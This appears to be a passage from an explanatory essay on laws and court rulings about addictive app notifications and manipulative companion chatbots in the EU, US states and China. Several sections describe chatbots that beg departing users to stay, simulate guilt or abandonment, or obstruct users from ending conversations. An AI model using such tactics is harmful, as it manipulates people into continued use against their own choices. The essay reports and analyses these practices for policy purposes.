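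The Commission also plans a Digital Fairness Act to deal with dark patterns and addictive design under consumer law. The act could cover games, shops and learning apps as well as social platforms. The Commission's work programme scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so new duties are unlikely to apply soon.

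### Trials over social media design

American plaintiffs have sued platforms under ordinary injury law. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

The plaintiff's case concerned the combined effect of several features. The jury's verdict therefore doesn't establish whether notifications alone would make a company liable.

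The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million. That case was mainly about the sexual exploitation of children and misleading statements about safety, so it is less relevant to addictive design.

In November 2023, in a separate group of federal cases, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that the plaintiffs could not treat the timing and clustering of notifications as a product defect. She found that claims over notifications about other users' posts were barred by Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for other people's content. The First Amendment, which protects free speech, also barred claims over notifications about a platform's own content, such as awards. She allowed other claims to continue, including those about weak parental controls and the lack of tools for limiting one's own use.

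Before one of the federal trials, Meta tried to appeal on the basis of Section 230. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, refused to hear the appeal at that stage. The court held that Section 230 can provide a defence against liability but not immunity from being sued, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*.

Under Gonzalez Rogers's reasoning, a company is easier to sue for failing to offer a good way to limit use than for sending a notification at a bad time. A separate setting for streak reminders would therefore be a sensible precaution, and it would also help users.

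### Why Article 5 of the EU AI Act misses most reminders

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some kinds of manipulation by AI in any industry. The ban has applied since February 2025, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a manipulative system to fall under the ban, it must meet all of these conditions:

1. It uses techniques that people can't consciously perceive, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
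2. It aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. It leads someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. That decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The piano app sends its 11 p.m. message about people who are practising because this user responds to such news when she is alone. The hidden reason for the timing might meet the first condition. But she knows that the message is from a piano app and can ignore it, so it probably doesn't impair her judgement appreciably. Even if she would not otherwise have practised that night, ten minutes of scales is not significant harm.

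Most reminders do not meet the last condition because their effect on each person is small. A Duolingo reminder might lead to a short lesson, a food-delivery notification might cost someone £20, and a manipulative farewell might keep someone chatting for another minute or two. These effects may still be objectionable when millions of people experience them.

According to the Act's preamble, harm can build up over time. A child who loses half an hour of sleep to an app every school night loses about 95 hours over a 190-day school year. That could reasonably count as significant harm, but a regulator would still have to show that the system probably caused it.

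A separate ban covers AI that exploits people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. It requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not a deceptive technique. In its guidance, the Commission gives the example of a game that studies each child's behaviour and uses unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play.

Klenk's account of manipulation is far broader than Article 5's, because it requires neither harm nor distorted judgement. Legislators have good reason not to attach a 7% fine to that definition. But Article 5 doesn't cover the many practices that fall between the worst manipulation and honest reminders.

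The Digital Services Act fills part of this gap. It forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate people or otherwise impair their ability to decide freely, whether or not the design causes significant harm. But this rule applies only to platforms and excludes practices that EU consumer or data-protection law already covers.

### Rules for companion chatbots

California's SB 243 has applied to companion chatbots since January 2026. If a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that they are not talking to a human. Companies also need a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

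An earlier draft would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging "increased engagement, usage, or response rates". Legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill.

The rule on rewards was specific, but it would not have covered Replika's login streaks, because their rewards are predictable. The wording on engagement would have covered those rewards and many manipulative replies to users saying goodbye, but it could also have covered a useful suggestion to try again tomorrow. A ban on appeals to guilt when a user says goodbye would have been narrower and easier to enforce.

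New York has had a law on AI companions since November 2025, now Article 47 of the state's *General Business Law*. Companies must tell users of all ages that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. The law defines a companion partly by whether it asks unprompted questions about emotions. Messaging users first to ask how they are feeling could therefore help bring a chatbot under the law, but New York does not forbid such messages.

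A reminder every three hours does not help a person who tries to leave after 20 minutes, and there is little evidence so far that break reminders reduce unwanted use.

Some states have since regulated the content of messages. In 2026 Washington passed a law, due to take effect in January 2027, that prohibits "manipulative engagement techniques" aimed at minors. These include simulating loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a user wants to end a conversation, and urging users to return for emotional support. The prohibited techniques closely match those that De Freitas and colleagues found. Oregon passed a similar law for minors that year, which also restricts variable rewards, as California's bill would have done before that provision was dropped.

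China has gone further in protecting adults. Its interim measures on human-like AI services, in force since July 2026, require companies to remind people how long they have been chatting once they reach two hours of continuous use. Companies may not make psychological control or addiction a design goal. They must also give users an easy way to leave and may not obstruct them from doing so.

The rule on leaving is the most practical of these because regulators can test it by saying goodbye to a chatbot 200 times, as in the farewell audit, and counting how often it refuses to end the conversation. It would be far harder to prove that a company had designed its model to make people dependent.

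### Two messages under these rules

The table shows how the main rules would probably apply to two cases, assuming that the laws due in January 2027 take effect as written. In the first, a learning app sends a 12-year-old a streak reminder at 11 p.m. In the second, an adult says goodbye to a companion chatbot and gets a reply begging them to stay.

| Rule | Streak reminder at 11 p.m. | Chatbot that begs an adult to stay |
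|---|---|---|
| California SB 976 | Allowed, because the night limit starts at midnight and the app is probably not covered | Not covered |
| New York SAFE for Kids Act | Allowed, for the same reasons | Not covered |
| EU guidelines on minors | Should be off on a social platform, but a learning app is probably not covered | Not covered |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Allowed unless significant harm is likely | Allowed unless significant harm is likely |
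| California SB 243 | Not covered | Allowed |
| New York companion law | Not covered | Allowed, with a notice every three hours |
| Washington companion law | Not covered | Allowed, though banned if the user is a minor |
| China's interim measures | Not covered | Banned if the chatbot obstructs the user's exit |

The reminder falls an hour outside both American night-time limits. Duolingo's second streak warning, which can arrive at about 10 p.m., would also fall outside them. California's limit, if it were in force, would cover a similar message sent by a social network at 12:30 a.m. New York's limit might also cover that message, depending on whether it concerned a feed.

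Laws protect adults from chatbots that press them to keep talking mainly in China. In the EU, a regulator would need evidence of serious harm, such as evidence that a chatbot repeatedly kept someone from sleeping or seeking help. A single plea that delays a person for a minute would be very unlikely to count as serious harm.

### Whether learning apps are covered

Most of the definitions in these laws already exclude learning apps, so none of the laws needs a general exemption for them. California and New York regulate feeds of material from other users, whereas Duolingo writes its own lessons. According to Crowell & Moring's *New York Becomes First State to Restrict Addictive Social Media Features* (2026), New York's law applies only if such feeds account for at least 20% of use.

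Suppose children spend an average of 60 minutes a week on a maths app, 9 of them on a personalised feed of classmates' posts. The feed's share would be 15%, below the threshold if time were the measure. If they spent 15 minutes on the feed, its share would be 25%, and the app could come under the law. New York's limit would then apply to notifications about the feed but probably not to reminders about maths.

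California's "significant part" test is less precise. Nelson listed ESPN.com, chess.com and other sites to show how hard it was to tell from the evidence which sites the law covered. Davila's earlier order had assumed that the law did not cover ESPN. If it does, his example no longer shows that the law is underinclusive, though other examples, including Duolingo, would be easy to find.

The EU's rules for online platforms cover services that publish users' content, unless this is a minor, secondary feature, so they probably wouldn't cover a learning app with a small friends page. The AI Act covers a learning app that uses AI to choose reminders, but few reminders would meet Article 5's conditions for a ban. EU consumer law also applies to learning apps and already bans unfair practices that distort consumers' decisions.

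A late notification can wake a child whether it comes from a learning app or a video app, so a rule to protect children's sleep should arguably cover both. A learning app's purpose is still a reason to treat its lessons differently from a video feed.

### Free speech

Platforms argue that choosing what to show people is a form of speech. The US Supreme Court accepted this in 2024 for content moderation, such as removing posts that promote Nazi ideas. It left open whether the same protection covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour.

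Meta, Google and TikTok later challenged SB 976 themselves, but in August 2026 Judge Davila refused to block its limits on feeds (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). Davila called a personalised feed "merely a mirror" of what users appear to want. In his view, a platform recommends cat videos because it predicts that people will watch them, whereas a platform that bans content about self-harm is making a value judgement.

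The three companies are appealing. In October, the state told the Ninth Circuit that personalised feeds are "habit-forming, addictive, and cause an array of harms to children", according to MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026).

Davila's reasoning implies that the more purely a company selects material by engagement, the weaker its claim to be expressing a view. This resembles Klenk's test of whether a sender cares about anything besides the response.

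But the argument is harder to apply to notifications. A bandit algorithm may choose "Keep your streak" because it brings people back, but the message still has meaning, and a person at the company may have written it. Davila treated the notification limits as a restriction on speech even though he doubted that engagement-based feeds were expressive. Legislators might have more success regulating how software selects and times messages than regulating their content, but Gonzalez Rogers's ruling suggests that even timing could be protected.

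In *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights*, Mackey (2026) explains why the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes SB 976. The group argues that recommendations help young people find speech they would otherwise miss, and that young people should not need a parent's permission to receive them. Nelson replies that minors can still search for any post or follow its creator. This is a good answer for a teenager who knows what to look for, but a weaker one for a teenager who doesn't know that a support group exists.

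Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, objects that a separate New York law on addictive features forces websites to display warnings written by the state. NetChoice sued over the law in November 2026. Companies could make a similar argument against mandatory break reminders. A required statement that a chatbot isn't human is easier to defend than a warning that a feature damages mental health, because the first is a plain fact and the second is open to dispute.

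Courts have also not settled whether a chatbot's replies count as speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's death declined to hold, at that early stage, that Character.AI's output was protected speech. If other courts agree, laws like Washington's will be easier to defend than limits on notifications written by people.

### Vague rules

A law must give companies fair notice of what it forbids. NetChoice argued that "addictive feed" was too vague and pejorative. Nelson rejected this argument because SB 976 defines the term by how a feed selects posts, without relying on the word "addictive". Some cases may be borderline, but a company can compare its software with the definition.

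Another Californian law, the Age-Appropriate Design Code, prohibits dark patterns that lead children into actions a company has reason to know are "materially detrimental" to their well-being. In *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), the Ninth Circuit kept this part of the law blocked as too vague. For example, a company would struggle to predict whether a prompt showing a crying owl is materially detrimental to a child who then practises Spanish for five minutes.

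The two rulings leave legislators with a trade-off between precision and breadth. Precise rules on feeds and hours can survive a vagueness challenge but don't cover many manipulative messages, while a general ban on harmful design may be too vague to enforce. Washington's law may be a compromise, since a court can check whether a chatbot claimed to feel abandoned when a child said goodbye. Terms such as "excessive praise" in similar rules would be harder to apply.

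### Whose choice it is

NetChoice also argues that these laws take decisions away from families. Its vice president Amy Bos says in *New York's Final SAFE for Kids Rules Cement an Unconstitutional Censorship Regime* that "New York doesn't need to replace parents". But both states let parents consent to the restricted features, so the laws change the default and leave the final decision to families, though many will probably keep the default.

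A 17-year-old who wants late-night alerts from a friend abroad can't give consent, even if the alerts do no harm. California's proposed rules would give minors some say. A company would need a minor's permission before asking a parent for consent, and either the minor or the parent could withdraw consent at any time. Teenagers could therefore refuse the features, but they would still need a parent's consent to use them.

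Adults may also have to prove their age to avoid restrictions meant for children. Davila noted that some tools can estimate age in the background without asking for documents, but these tools rely on personal data and make mistakes. According to ZwillGen's *New York's Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026), New York's rules set standards for accuracy and privacy instead of requiring one technology. The loss of privacy is a more serious objection than the expense. California estimates that its proposed rules will cost companies with the most users an average of about $92,000 in the first year, which is trivial for Meta.

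The autonomy objection is stronger for companion chatbots because many users are adults who want a character with feelings. Someone role-playing with a jealous lover may want it to protest when they leave, and a ban on all displays of sadness would spoil the role play. A rule that the chatbot must stop when the user clearly asks to leave would interfere much less, because the character could still say it will miss them. Companies could also let adults opt in to a more dramatic farewell, as Joshi and colleagues recommend for simulated emotion in general.
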